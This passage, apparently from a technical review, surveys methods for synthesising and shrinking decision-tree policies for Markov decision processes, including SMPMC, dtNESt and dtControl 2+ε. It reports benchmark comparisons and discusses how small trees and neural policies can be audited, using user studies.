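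Z3 handles the "for all" by alternating between two searches. It first finds a candidate policy, then holds it fixed and looks for an environment in which it is not viable. If there is none, the candidate solves the problem. Otherwise, the environment it finds is a counterexample, and Z3 excludes the candidate, possibly along with others, and looks for a new one.

Suppose the beetle may start in any corner except the target. One candidate policy moves it west on red, east on green and blue, and north on yellow. This policy reaches the target from the bottom left but not from the bottom right, so Z3 excludes it. The next candidate moves the beetle east on red and blue and north on green and yellow, and reaches the target from all three corners.

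This exchange resembles the original CEGIS loop for ordinary programs, with environments in place of inputs. Z3 does not need to try the environments one by one, because the bounds also apply here. When the candidate policy is fixed and the environment is only partly fixed, Storm computes the lowest value that the remaining environments allow. If that value is at least ν, the policy works in all of them.

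### Counting nodes instead of levels

To limit a tree to N nodes, Heck and colleagues give each node i five unknowns:

- leaf_i determines whether the node is a leaf.
- prop_i selects the variable that the node tests.
- const_i is the threshold of the test or, in a leaf, the action.
- left_i and right_i are the node's children.

Exactly (N + 1)/2 nodes must be leaves, and every node except the root must have exactly one parent. A final constraint makes the policy take the action the tree assigns to each state.

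Here Z3 also determines the tree's shape, which is fixed in a dtPAYNT template. A tree with 15 nodes has seven tests, which can be arranged in 429 ways, from a balanced tree of depth 3 to a chain of depth 7.

The node limit makes it possible to prove that a tree is the smallest. If the formula has no solution for n nodes but has one for n + 2, then n + 2 is the smallest size. Binary trees have an odd number of nodes, so there is no size in between. There is also no solution with fewer than n nodes, because it could be padded to n nodes. Replacing a leaf with a test that has the same action on both sides adds two nodes without changing the policy. The argument requires a proof that n nodes are too few, so a timeout at n is not enough.

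"Smallest" here means the smallest tree that reaches ν, and a higher threshold may require a larger tree. SMPMC does not maximise the value, so to find the best tree of a given size, a user would have to raise ν until no tree of that size reaches it. In the experiments, Storm computed values only to a precision of 10⁻⁴, so SMPMC might misjudge a tree whose value is that close to the threshold.

### What SMPMC solved in half an hour

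Heck and colleagues ran 372 benchmarks on a single processor core, with limits of 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory for each. No existing tool could search for trees that work in several environments, so they wrote a baseline that puts the whole problem, including the values of the Markov chains, into a single SMT query. They also compared against the search methods in PAYNT. The table shows how many benchmarks each method solved, either by finding a solution or by proving that none exists.

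| Problem | Benchmarks | SMPMC | Abstraction refinement | CEGIS | Single SMT query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust trees | 112 | 77 | not supported | not supported | 24 |
| Constrained synthesis, one environment | 72 | 54 | not supported | 54 | 31 |
| Robust policies of any form | 82 | 43 | 43 | not supported | 7 |
| Plain synthesis | 106 | 88 | 86 | 24 | 30 |

The 112 benchmarks for robust trees combine 14 models with eight size limits, from 1 to 15 nodes. SMPMC found a tree in 40 cases and proved that none exists in 37. A model with a three-node tree also has trees of every larger size, so these answers are not independent, and the results per model are more informative. SMPMC established the smallest size for nine of the 14 models and only ruled out small trees for the other five. The table shows some of these results.

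| Model | Largest size ruled out | Smallest tree found | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| rover-1000-bf | none | 1 node | 6 s |
| pacman-6 | 1 node | 3 nodes | 13 s |
| avoid-8-2-bf | 1 node | 3 nodes | 1,191 s |
| Rocks-6-4 | 3 nodes | 5 nodes | 249 s |
| refuel-04 | 5 nodes | 7 nodes | 2 s |
| obstacles-2-3, two memory nodes | 13 nodes | 15 nodes | 5 s |
| catch-5 | 7 nodes | none | timeout from 9 nodes |
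| obstacles-3-3, three memory nodes | 15 nodes | none | not tried above 15 |

The single SMT query found trees for only one model, refuel-04, and took 213 seconds to find the seven-node tree that SMPMC found in two seconds. It is unknown whether any larger tree would work for catch-5 or the last model in the table.

A larger size limit can make the search harder. On Rocks-6-4, SMPMC took 249 seconds with a limit of five nodes and 1,135 seconds with nine, and it timed out with 11, even though adding redundant nodes to the five-node tree would have solved the larger cases.

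Of the 72 benchmarks for constrained synthesis, 64 require a tree in a partially observable model, and the other eight require a Markov chain that also stays within a cost limit. SMPMC and CEGIS each solved one benchmark that the other could not. CEGIS can use the same tree constraints, so it can also prove that a tree is the smallest. Both tools showed that a tree for the model refuel-06 needs 11 nodes. These results give no clear reason to prefer conflicts from unfinished policies when there is only one environment.

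In the plain problems, the task is to find a controller with limited memory or a suitable Markov chain from a family. CEGIS solved few benchmarks partly because it does not support 57 of the 106. It solved 24 of the remaining 49. Abstraction refinement solved eight benchmarks that no other method could, and SMPMC solved five such benchmarks, so neither replaces the other.

The number of states had little effect on the running time. SMPMC solved a power management problem with 1.65 million states in 46 seconds and two iterations. On a grid model with 54 states, it took 709 seconds and about 576,000 iterations to prove that no controller with three memory nodes was good enough. Abstraction refinement took 19 seconds for the same proof. SMPMC is slow when it has to collect many conflicts, and a small model can require more conflicts than a large one.

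Heck and colleagues did not compare SMPMC with dtPAYNT or OMDT. All of their tree benchmarks involve several environments or partial observation, and none allows more than 15 nodes. The experiments therefore do not show how SMPMC would perform on the ordinary MDPs that the other tree tools were built for.

### One tree for 6,561 rooms

Rocks-6-4 comes from earlier work on a related problem. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) looks for policies for a whole family of MDPs, but allows a different policy for each one. In its example, a robot has to bring coffee to a desk without bumping into a chair, and it learns where the chair is when it enters the room. The result is a policy tree rather than an ordinary decision tree. Its inner nodes test the environment, such as the position of the chair, and each leaf contains either a complete policy or a note that no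 policy is good enough for the rooms that reach that leaf.

To cover many environments with one leaf, the method turns the family into a two-player game. The first player chooses an action, and the second chooses the environment in which it takes effect. If the first player can still reach the goal with the required probability, that player's policy works in every environment in the family. If not, the result may be inconclusive, and the method splits the family and tries again. In one benchmark, the method took under half an hour to find 246 policies that together covered 94 million MDPs. Solving the MDPs one at a time covered only 3.7% of them in 24 hours.

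The game gives the second player too much power, because that player may switch to another environment at every step. In Rocks-6-4, the robot has to visit four places on a 6 × 6 grid (called desks in the 2024 paper and rocks in the later one), which can be arranged in 6,561 ways. Andriushchenko and colleagues pointed out that a policy that visits every cell works for all of these arrangements. But whenever a family contains more than one arrangement, the second player can move a desk off the robot's path. The method therefore had to split the family into single MDPs and produced 6,561 policies, which a clean-up step reduced to 2,238. Solving each MDP separately was about five times faster.

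SMPMC does not have this problem when it tests a complete policy, because the environment that it returns as a counterexample has to stay the same for the whole run. It found a single policy for all arrangements, in the form of a tree with five nodes:

- If x ≥ 6, go up.
- Otherwise, if y ≥ 2, go left.
- Otherwise, go down.

The tree never outputs the action "right". Instead, it relies on the 10% chance that each move takes the robot to the left of its direction of travel. On the bottom row, the robot pushes down against the wall until it slips to the right. When it reaches the last column, it moves up until it slips left into one of the rows. It then travels left along this row and sometimes slips to the row below. The robot keeps going round in a spiral, and since it can enter any row, it eventually visits every cell.

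The robot needs an average of ten attempts for each step to the right, so crossing the bottom row from end to end takes about 50 attempts. The 2024 paper evaluates policies by the probability of reaching the goal, so slowness doesn't lower the policy's score. The policy is also robust only to changes in the positions of the rocks. On a floor without slipping, the robot would get stuck on the bottom row.

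The size limit probably helped SMPMC find this policy. In the experiments on robust policies of any form, no tool solved the model of the same name, which has about 10³²⁹ possible policies, within 30 minutes. There are far fewer trees with five nodes. If the tree could test only the two coordinates and choose only among four directions, there would be 2 · 10² · 4³ = 12,800 of them. Similarly, no tool solved avoid-8-2-bf without a size limit, but it has a tree with three nodes.

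Finding one memoryless policy for a given list of MDPs is NP-complete, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues, whereas finding a separate policy for each takes polynomial time. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study the cases in between. Their program, KAPS, prepares k policies in advance, and the user picks one when the environment becomes known, shortly before the start. KAPS does not apply the same threshold to every environment, since some may be harder than others. It minimises the largest regret, where the regret of a policy σ in an environment M is

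V*(M) − V(M, σ),

the loss compared with the best policy for that environment. An outer search distributes the environments among k groups, and an inner search finds the best policy for each group by restricting the available actions state by state. In the experiments, the step from one policy to two always reduced the regret most, often to nearly zero. KAPS limits the number of policies but not their size, and each one still specifies an action for every state separately.

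## Shrinking large trees within an allowed loss, 2025 to 2026

Some models have no good tree of depth 8, and searching all deeper trees would take too long. dtControl can build a tree for such a model in seconds, but the tree may have hundreds of nodes. Since 2025, researchers have looked for ways to shrink such trees without losing more than a set amount of value.

### Replacing one subtree at a time

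Andriushchenko and colleagues used dtPAYNT for this in the last experiment of their 2025 paper. The procedure has four steps:

1. dtControl builds a tree for an optimal policy.
2. The program picks an inner node and frees all the labels in the subtree below it, including the test at the node itself. The rest of the tree stays as it is.
3. dtPAYNT searches for a smaller subtree to put in that place.
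4. If the whole tree's value is still close enough to the optimum, the program keeps the replacement and moves on to another node.

All states outside the freed subtree have a fixed action, so dtPAYNT has to choose actions only for the states inside it. These states can be a small part of a very large model.

The marsh with the four stepping stones shows how one replacement can make another possible. The optimal tree first tests x ≤ 1, then separates stone 0 from stone 1 and stone 2 from stone 3. Suppose the user accepts a loss of 0.2. At first, dtPAYNT cannot replace the subtree for stones 2 and 3, because with a single leaf there the robot sinks at least three times out of four. It can replace the subtree for stones 0 and 1 with the leaf "road", which gets the robot across with probability 0.8. The robot then never steps on stones 2 and 3, so "road" can replace that subtree too. Both leaves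 now have the same action, so they merge into one. Imitation could not find this leaf, but dtPAYNT can because it evaluates a subtree by its effect on the value.

The procedure can also miss a smaller tree. On the grid four cells wide and two high, breaking ties in favour of "up" led to a tree that tests y ≤ 0 and then, for the top row, x ≤ 2. The test x ≤ 2 alone is enough for an optimal policy. But if dtPAYNT may change only the lower test, it can't shrink the tree, because no single action works for the whole top row. To find the smaller tree, it must be able to change the root test as well.

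Andriushchenko and colleagues tried the procedure on two models for which dtPAYNT alone had found no good small tree. They first freed subtrees of depth 7 and, after processing all of them, freed subtrees of depth 6. The table gives the number of inner nodes.

| Model | States | Nodes before | Nodes after | Depth before | Depth after | Subtrees tried | Subtrees replaced | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
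| csma | 1.5 million | 236 | 22 | 19 | 6 | 34 | 24 | 30 minutes |
| Consensus protocol | 23,000 | 841 | 452 | 19 | 16 | 54 | 37 | 1 hour |

Both final trees have a normalised value of 0.99. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed an absolute error of 1% relative to the optimal policy, not the previous tree, so the total loss from 24 or 37 replacements cannot exceed 1%. In their slides, they report that the csma tree achieves 99.5% of the optimal performance.

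The consensus model is smaller than the csma model but ended up with the larger tree. With 452 tests, that tree is still far too large for a person to read. Its depth of 16 means that the program never freed the root, so the first tests are probably still the ones that dtControl chose greedily. The csma tree became shallow enough for the program to free the whole tree.

### dtNESt

Andriushchenko and colleagues developed the idea into a local search, which they published in July 2025 with Debraj Chakraborty, who had worked on 1–2–3–Go!, and Jan Křetínský, who had worked on dtControl. Their tool, dtNESt, looks for better trees in a limited neighbourhood of the current one. According to Kinská and colleagues, it builds a tree with dtControl, shrinks its subtrees one after another with dtPAYNT, and feeds the result back to both tools.

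Running dtControl again can help with the fixed root. A tree with replaced subtrees defines a new policy, and dtControl can build a fresh tree for that policy, with a new test at the top. dtPAYNT then has different subtrees to work on. The search still cannot prove that its final tree is the smallest, because a smaller one may lie outside every neighbourhood it has explored.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report far smaller trees on models much larger than optimal tree learners can handle. In tests by Kinská and colleagues, dtNESt cut dtControl's tree for a csma model from 125 total nodes to 25, and its tree for the Israeli–Jalfon protocol with ten processes from 1,317 to 719. The second result is weak because every policy is optimal for that protocol. dtNESt could have replaced any subtree with a single leaf, but it stopped long before making all the possible replacements.

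### Which optimal actions may the tree use?

dtControl 2+ε, which Kinská and colleagues presented in 2026, reduces the task before a tree exists. Storm first computes the optimal value and an optimal policy. The tool then builds training data that leave as many decisions open as possible. A state may have several allowed actions, and many states drop out of the data altogether.

Doing this by allowing every action that achieves the optimal value can make the resulting tree suboptimal. In the earlier example with two states, "left" in s and "right" in t lead to the goal. All four actions are optimal, but a tree that chooses "right" in s and "left" in t never reaches the goal.

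There is also no single largest set of allowed actions. One can safely allow both actions in s if t allows only "right", or both actions in t if s allows only "left", but not both of these at once. Kinská and colleagues therefore use a rule that may leave out some harmless actions. Let r(s) be the smallest number of steps in which optimal actions can lead from s to the goal with positive probability. The data allow action α in s if

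- V(s, α) = V(s), where V(s, α) is the value of taking α once and then acting optimally, and
- some next state s′ with P(s, α, s′) > 0 has r(s′) < r(s).

Any combination of such actions is optimal. Because of the second condition, the process has some chance of moving closer to the goal from every state with positive value, so with probability 1 it ends up either at the goal or in a state from which the goal cannot be reached. The first condition ensures that no step lowers the expected value, so the process reaches the goal with exactly the optimal probability. If the aim is only to avoid bad states, progress does not matter, and the tool allows every action with the optimal value.

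In the two-state example, the rule allows only "left" in s and "right" in t, so a tree still needs three nodes. A further rule adds the fallback action, a uniformly random choice, to the actions allowed in the data for any state where all actions have the same value. Both states then allow the random choice, so a single leaf is enough. The robot reaches the goal with probability 1 because it moves towards the goal half of the time. Allowing the random choice is safer than allowing each action separately, since random choices cannot keep the robot moving between s and t forever.

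Allowing more actions can also make the task harder, because the extra actions may lead to states that Storm's policy never reaches, and the tree has to handle those states too. The tool can therefore build three kinds of data. "Controller" contains only Storm's policy, "Permissive" contains everything the rules allow, and "Combined" contains the permissive choices that never leave the states Storm's policy reaches.

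If we first computed an ε-optimal policy and then learned a tree for it, the policy would still fix an action in every state, and it might use up the whole allowed loss before the tree became any smaller.

### States where the choice does not matter

The tool next deletes states from the data. The tree may then take any action in them. It uses four tests for this.

It deletes states where the data allow every action, including all states with only one action. It also deletes states that no policy consistent with the data can reach.

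The agency test compares the best and the worst that can happen from a state:

agency(s) = P_max(s reaches the goal) − P_min(s reaches the goal).

If the agency is 0, nothing the policy does from s onwards can change the result. The tool also deletes states with an agency below ε. A run may pass through a hundred such states, but the losses do not add up, because the agency of the first one already covers all later decisions. The total loss is

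Σ_s Pr(s is the first low-agency state on the run) · (loss from s onwards) ≤ ε.

The dominance test concerns states where the current choice does not matter but later ones do. State s′ dominates s if every policy leads from s to s′ with probability 1. Suppose a robot can take either of two corridors to the same door. If only reaching the goal counts, the choice of corridor does not matter, even if the robot has an important decision to make at the door. If the aim is to save time, the choice is irrelevant only if both corridors take equally long.

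None of the four tests makes another redundant. For example, a state whose only action leads to a second state, where the choice of action is decisive, has high agency, but the second state dominates it. If a state leads to the goal or a dead end with probability ½ each, whatever the policy does, it has agency 0, but nothing dominates it because neither outcome is certain.

Most of the reduction does not depend on the allowed loss. Raising ε from 0 to 0.01 increased the average share of states that the agency test could delete from 8.1% to only 8.7%. After all four tests, the "Combined" data contained about 0.1% of a model's states on average, and never more than 13.3%. The number of states that remain can depend more on the objective than on the size of the model. For one wireless network with 345,000 states, 11 remained when the objective was to minimise the cost and 10,000 when it was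 to maximise it.

### Learning, pruning and checking the tree

The learner splits the remaining data greedily, as dtControl does, but it can give some states more weight than others. A state's weight can be its number of visits in simulations, as Brázdil and colleagues proposed in 2015, or its agency. It can also be the difference in value between the state's best and worst actions, as in VIPER. Alternatively, all states can have equal weight.

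So far, the tree must agree with the data in every remaining state. Kinská and colleagues prove that any such tree is ε-optimal, so they call these steps safe. Two more steps let the tree deviate from the data.

The first is early stopping, in which the learner makes a leaf as soon as the entropy falls below a threshold, initially 0.5. If nine out of ten equally weighted states need one action and the tenth needs another, the entropy is 0.47 and the learner stops splitting. The leaf gets the action with the largest total weight among the states that allow it. If the finished tree loses more than ε, the tool lowers the threshold by 0.1 and learns a new tree. The sixth attempt, if needed, uses a threshold of 0 and produces a tree that fits the data exactly.

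The tool then prunes the tree. For each inner node whose two children are both leaves, it merges the leaves and uses Storm to compute the value of the resulting tree. It keeps the merger that loses the least value, if the total loss is still at most ε, and then repeats the process on the smaller tree. Because each round can take many model-checking runs, the tool prunes only trees with fewer than 50 nodes.

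| Step | Possible loss | Does ε-optimality depend on checking the tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing several optimal actions or the random choice | none | no |
| Deleting unreachable states, dominated states and states where all actions are allowed | none | no |
| Deleting states with low agency | at most ε in total | no |
| Giving zero weight to states that the simulations missed | no bound | yes |
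| Early stopping | no bound | yes |
| Pruning | no bound | yes, after every merger |

The original 2015 method gives unvisited states zero weight, but the tool's version gives them a weight of 10⁻⁶, which keeps them in the data and makes the step safe.

Storm compares the whole tree with the optimum, so ε limits the total loss from all steps. If the tree fails this check, the tool relaxes the unsafe steps and learns the tree again. Without the unsafe steps, the tree is ε-optimal by construction, so the user does not have to start over with new settings.

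On the hillside with the repair site, the safe steps alone cut the tree from 33 nodes to 21. Cutting it further to five nodes required an allowed loss of ε = 0.001, which let the tool remove parts that matter only in very unlikely runs.

Pruning removes decisions but seldom finds a different strategy, because a merged leaf can only get an action listed in the data for one of its states. In the marsh, taking the road is not optimal on any stone, so it never enters the data. With ε = 0.2 and tests of the form x ≤ b, dtControl 2+ε would still keep all three tests, although the single leaf "road" is good enough. Subtree replacement can find that leaf. Kinská and colleagues suggest combining their tool with dtNESt, but the current dtNESt program cannot take their tool's trees as input.

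dtControl 2+ε also handles tasks that need memory, such as picking up a package before delivering it. Users write these in linear temporal logic, a language for conditions on the order of events. The tree then tests an extra variable for the state of the memory. Storm numbers the memory states arbitrarily, and the numbers may change from run to run, so a test such as "memory ≤ 2" tells a reader very little. Kinská and colleagues tried this only on a few examples of their own, since no suitable benchmarks exist.

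### The comparison on 38 benchmarks

Kinská and colleagues used 34 benchmarks from a standard collection, with 40,000 to 500,000 states each, and four smaller ones from earlier work on dtControl. They regard a tree with at most 15 nodes in total as small enough to explain. The tool produced such a tree for 15 benchmarks at ε = 0, for 28 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and for 30 at ε = 0.01, including the 18 single leaves.

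The large jump between ε = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁶ is partly a numerical effect. In ten of the runs at ε = 0, Storm's own policy missed the optimum by more than 10⁻¹⁴ in a second check, so the tool stopped. These runs count as failures, so up to ten of the 13 additional small trees may have appeared only because the looser tolerance let the tool continue.

Some of the single-leaf trees are also weak evidence that the method works well. In four of the 38 benchmarks, every state has agency 0, so all policies are equally good.

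An absolute ε also works poorly for rare events. Suppose a programmer wants to know how a scheduler can provoke an error, and the worst scheduler does so with probability 0.005. At ε = 0.01, a tree that never provokes the error passes the test. The pruning procedure immediately returns a trivial tree if the largest achievable value is below ε. For such a property, ε has to be much smaller than the error probability.

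The table compares the smallest trees from dtControl 2+ε with those of the other tools.

| Other tool | Loss it was allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| dtControl 2 | none | always larger, by a factor of more than 100 on 12 benchmarks |
| dtNESt | none | never smaller where both tools finished; at least twice as large on 23 benchmarks and over ten times as large on 10 |
| 2015 method, reimplemented | same ε | always larger, and sometimes not ε-optimal |
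| dtPAYNT | same ε | solved 15 benchmarks, with a larger tree on 9 |

These figures favour dtControl 2+ε because they use the smallest tree from 12 configurations, one for each combination of the three kinds of data and the four weightings. If each configuration had the full time limit, as the description suggests, the tool had up to four hours per benchmark, while its competitors had 20 minutes. Kinská and colleagues also ran three configurations within a total of 20 minutes, which is the fairer comparison with dtNESt. With few exceptions, these still gave smaller trees than dtNESt, often at most half the size.

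dtNESt also had to find optimal trees, while dtControl 2+ε could use its allowance. Kinská and colleagues chose this setting because dtNESt did worse with a positive ε. It mostly stopped with internal errors, and sometimes it returned a larger tree than before. Its published version worked only on particular models, so they used a development version after contacting the developers. The results may therefore say more about the state of that program than about local search. A deliberate bias against dtNESt is unlikely, since Křetínský is an author of both tools.

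Node counts also don't measure the complexity of each test. dtControl 2+ε can use richer tests than dtPAYNT, which tests one variable at a time, including in the subtrees it builds for dtNESt.

In further runs without the tests for agency, dominance and fully open choices, the trees before pruning were two to three times as large on average. Without early stopping, they were about 10% larger at ε = 0 and about 60% larger at ε = 0.01. Pruning then shrank the trees by an average of 16% to 30% at ε = 0 and 42% to 58% at ε = 0.01, depending on the kind of data. Much of the reduction therefore involves no loss of value, and the allowed loss mainly helps in the later steps.

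The method does not prove that a tree is the smallest possible unless the tree has a single node. Both splitting and pruning are greedy, and less data does not always lead to a smaller tree. In at least one run, switching off the data reductions made the tree more than ten times smaller. Trying 12 configurations and keeping the smallest tree helps because it is hard to predict which configuration will work, but that tree may still be much larger than necessary.

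## Auditing a small tree and auditing a neural policy

Engineers want small trees mainly so that they can check them. Checking a policy can mean computing how well it performs on a model, proving that a property holds across a set of states, or reading the policy's rule to look for mistakes. A small tree's advantage over a neural network differs greatly between these tasks, and it is almost zero for computing performance.

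### Computing the value

If an MDP is finite and fits in memory, an auditor can evaluate a neural policy as exactly as a tree policy. A program starts in the initial state, queries the policy for an action, adds every state that the action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until there are none left. The result is the induced Markov chain, and Storm computes its value from the same equations whether the actions came from a tree, a table or a network.

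The queries take little compute. For the csma model with 1.5 million states, a network with 10,000 weights would need about 15 billion multiplications to choose an action in every state, which an ordinary processor can do in under a minute. The last step of dtControl 2+ε, which compares the tree's value with the optimum, would therefore work for a network too. The chain can also be used to check other properties, such as whether the robot can ever drive away from the charger with an almost empty battery.

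One small remaining difference is that rounding may change a network's action. The network picks the action with the highest score, so if two scores are nearly equal, the device may choose a different action from the one the auditor saw. A tree that compares integers does not have this problem.

When a model is too large to store, exact evaluation fails for trees and networks alike. In *Digging for Decision Trees*, Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024) modelled an open-pit mine in which a dispatcher tells each truck which shovel or dump to drive to next, aiming to move as much material as possible in one shift. On four of their seven mines, a model checker ran out of memory even for a simpler version of this objective. They therefore simulated each policy until the confidence interval for its value extended only 1% to either side. Simulation uses only the policy's actions, so it would have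 worked equally well for a network.

### Proving a property in many states at once

If the variables are continuous, or the states too numerous to list, the auditor has to reason about whole regions. Suppose a robot must never go right when its battery level is at most 2. In a tree with single-variable tests, each leaf covers a box of states. The auditor takes each leaf whose action is "right" and checks whether its box overlaps the forbidden region by comparing two limits for each variable. A tree with 23 leaves and five variables takes at most 115 comparisons, however many states there are.

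When "up" is unavailable, the robot falls back on a random action, so a leaf labelled "up" can still send it right. The auditor has to include such leaves in this check. An overlap is a fault only if the robot can reach the states in question.

The same question is harder to answer for a network. A common type consists of units that compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output max(0, z). If the auditor knew whether z was positive for every unit, they could treat the network as a linear function and use a linear program to determine whether "right" ever gets the highest score in the region. But h units allow up to 2^h combinations of signs, about 1.8 · 10¹⁹ for 64 units. Verifiers compute bounds that rule out most of these combinations early, but they may still have to examine many.

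Such counts exaggerate the difference between trees and networks. When a property concerns many steps, the number of cases grows exponentially for a tree too, since a run of T steps can pass through L leaves in up to L^T different sequences. The toy Pong proof, with 16 leaves and 40 steps, has about 10⁴⁸ possible sequences, yet Z3 completed it in less than five seconds. A network with 2^h combinations may likewise be easy to verify.

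Measurements would better show whether trees are easier to verify than networks, but few exist. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues timed the verification of a tree against that of a network, using the verifier Reluplex, and the tree was clearly faster. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote in 2025 that networks remain hard to analyse "despite the tremendous progress" in verifying them, but they say this only in their introduction, and their experiments compare trees only with other trees. It is still unclear how large the tree's advantage would be against a current verifier.

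Symbolic reasoning gives trees a clearer advantage when a proof must cover models of every size. Azeem and colleagues' tree for a chain of k blocks tests only the position within a block, so anyone who has checked the rule for one block can extend the argument to all k by hand. A network trained on the same small instance might behave just as well on long chains, but proving this would require showing that its output stays correct for arbitrarily large block numbers.

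### Three protocols and their trees

To find faults in a policy by reading it, a person needs a rule short enough to follow and a reason to believe that its tests matter. Kinská and colleagues discuss three protocols for which their tool reduced large trees to very small ones. The table gives total node counts.

| Protocol and objective | dtControl 2 | dtNESt | dtControl 2+ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| csma, two stations: minimise the time until both have sent | 125 | 25 | 5 at ε = 10⁻⁶, 3 at ε = 0.01 |
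| Pnueli–Zuck, five processes: maximise the probability that process 1 reaches a given stage | 171,373 | not given | 1 |
| Israeli–Jalfon, ten processes: reach a state with exactly one token | 1,317 | 719 | no data left to learn from |

In the csma model, two stations share a bus, and after a collision each waits for a random time before it tries again. The tree with five nodes gives this rule:

- If station 1 is in its initial phase or transmitting, and there is no collision on the bus, let it finish.
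- If station 1 is in one of these phases and there is a collision, trigger collision detection.
- If station 1 is waiting or done, let station 2 finish.

The fastest strategy is to give one station priority and serve the other when the first has nothing to do. This would have been hard to extract from 125 nodes. With ε = 0.01, the tree no longer tests for collisions and only chooses between the two stations. The expected time rises by at most 0.01, so the missing branch hardly affects the objective. Collisions still happen, but the action that lets station 1 finish is then probably unavailable, and the fallback action is used instead.

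Whether the tree can serve as a controller also depends on who makes these choices. If no central dispatcher controls the timing in a real network, the tree describes the most favourable course of events, and nobody could install it.

In the Pnueli–Zuck model, the scheduler decides which process acts next, and under the objective its choices are meant to help process 1. The single leaf favours one move by process 1 and otherwise chooses at random. Kinská and colleagues conclude that all of the scheduler's choices are optimal. As in the example with the states s and t, each choice is optimal by itself, but not every policy made up of these choices is optimal. A scheduler that never lets process 1 act would presumably keep it where it is, and the random choices prevent this by repeatedly giving process 1 a turn.

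The tiny tree reveals a weakness in the question here. An engineer who worries that a process might wait forever should ask for the lowest probability rather than the highest.

In the Israeli–Jalfon protocol, the scheduler only picks which token in a ring of processes moves to a random neighbour. A short calculation shows why its choices don't matter. Take the gaps between neighbouring tokens around the ring and add up their squares. If the chosen token has a gap of a on one side and b on the other, its move changes the sum by

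(a + 1)² + (b − 1)² − a² − b² = 2 + 2(a − b),

or by 2 − 2(a − b) if it goes the other way. The average change is 2, whichever token the scheduler picks. When only one token is left, its single gap runs all the way round the ring, and the sum is 10² = 100. If all ten processes start with a token, the sum starts at 10, so the ring needs (100 − 10)/2 = 45 moves on average under every scheduler. The choices affect neither whether the ring stabilises nor how long it takes on average.

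A reader of dtControl 2's tree for this protocol would study 658 tests, none of which matters. The agency test shows this without any tree, and it would be just as useful to someone auditing a neural policy. Computing the optimal values is equally useful for the Pnueli–Zuck model. Of the three protocols, only csma has a tree with a rule worth reading.

### A test that should not be there

In the mine example, reading exposed something odd in the policy itself. Budde and colleagues searched for policies by sampling. Each policy is a 32-bit number, and a hash function turns that number and the current state into an action. In the lighter of two settings, the program draws 1,000 such numbers, simulates the policies, discards the worse half, simulates the rest twice as often, and repeats this until one is left.

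The mine with the fewest sites has five trucks, one shovel and two dumps. When the hash used all variables of the model, dtControl needed a tree of 269 nodes to represent the winning policy. One of the tree's tests concerned the program counter of a dump, a bookkeeping variable that should be irrelevant to where a truck goes. The test appears because the hash's output changes unpredictably whenever any variable changes. Much of the policy is therefore noise, which the tree reproduces.

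Budde and colleagues then let the policy depend only on a few selected variables, which record whether a truck has just been loaded or emptied and roughly how many trucks each site has to handle. With this restriction, a tree with three nodes was enough. Apart from the action that starts the simulation, the tree always sends the truck to the nearer dump.

A neural network could depend on the program counter just as easily. On a finite model, an auditor could detect this by changing the counter in every state and checking whether the action changes, but would first have to suspect the counter. In a tree, the auditor can read the variable's name in the node that tests it.

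The result in this example also depended heavily on people choosing the variables, which Budde and colleagues warn takes care and a good understanding of the case. The trees were only slightly smaller than the plain lists of choices, and only when the policy could use all variables. A readable tree also need not describe an impressive policy. In these mines, a dispatcher choosing at random moved an amount closer to the best result found than to the worst. The sampled policies beat random choice by a statistically significant margin, while policies from Q-learning did no better than random choice.

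A reader who finds a fault in a tree can correct it by changing one leaf, and will know exactly which states the change affects. dtControl 2+ε also exports its trees in a format that other programs can apply to different versions of the model. A network has no visible rule for each region that someone can rewrite without disturbing the others, but an engineer can retrain it or put an exception in front of it. The repair of the Pong tree was such an exception, a new test at the root, and it would have worked just as well in front of a network.

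### Studies with people

All this assumes that people can follow a small tree. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption by giving 15 people an online questionnaire. Each participant received three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. To make the network easier to calculate by hand, the researchers removed its activation functions and reduced every weight to one of two values. Participants worked out each policy's action in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable they found the policy.

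The type of policy clearly affected the ratings (F(2, 28) = 19.12, p < 0.0001). Both the tree (t = 6.02) and the rule list (t = 4.24) scored significantly higher than the network. Participants also finished sooner with the tree (z = −4.07) and the list (z = −5.23) than with the network. The times were compared using Friedman's test, which ranks the three policies separately for each person. Its statistic was 26, out of a maximum of 30 for 15 people, so the policies ranked in a similar order for nearly everyone. At the end, participants saw the original network and consistently said they would have given up on it.

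This is good evidence that people find a tree less tiresome than a network, at least for a task with four variables. However, the two hypotheses concerned ratings and time, not whether the predictions were right. The study also did not vary the size of the tree, so it does not support any particular limit, such as the 15 nodes below which Kinská and colleagues regard a tree as explainable.

Cart-pole was also a favourable choice because its readable tree performs well. Silva and colleagues train trees with soft tests, then convert them into ordinary trees for people to read. On cart-pole, the converted tree scored 499.5 out of 500. In lunar lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the soft tree scored 97.9, the network 87.7 and the converted tree −88. Participants would have found the converted lunar lander tree just as easy to trace, even though its policy is bad.

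A more recent study, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), uses harder games. It trains trees and linear models to imitate neural policies, including some for Atari games. In the first of two tasks, participants receive a game state and the simplified policy and have to infer the action. In the second, they watch pairs of clips, one with the original policy and one with a simplified policy, and rate their trust in each on a five-point scale. The first task resembles an audit, but the second measures trust. A viewer who notices a fault should trust the policy less, so a high rating may only mean that the viewer missed a fault.

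*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler et al., 2025) compares linear policies, trees and networks using proxies for simulatability, or how easily a person can work out what a policy will do. Proxies make it easy to compare many policies, but they are useful only to the extent that they match how well people can actually predict a policy's actions.

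Neither questionnaire asks participants to find a planted mistake, which would be closer to a real audit than working out an action is. The evidence that trees help people find mistakes consists of individual cases, such as the tree that exposed a bug in the cruise-control model.

### What a small tree can leave out

A tree's node count doesn't measure how hard each test is to read, and even the simplest tests require the reader to know what the variables' values mean. The root of the csma tree tests whether s₁ ≤ 1, and only someone who knows the model can tell that this means "initial or transmitting".

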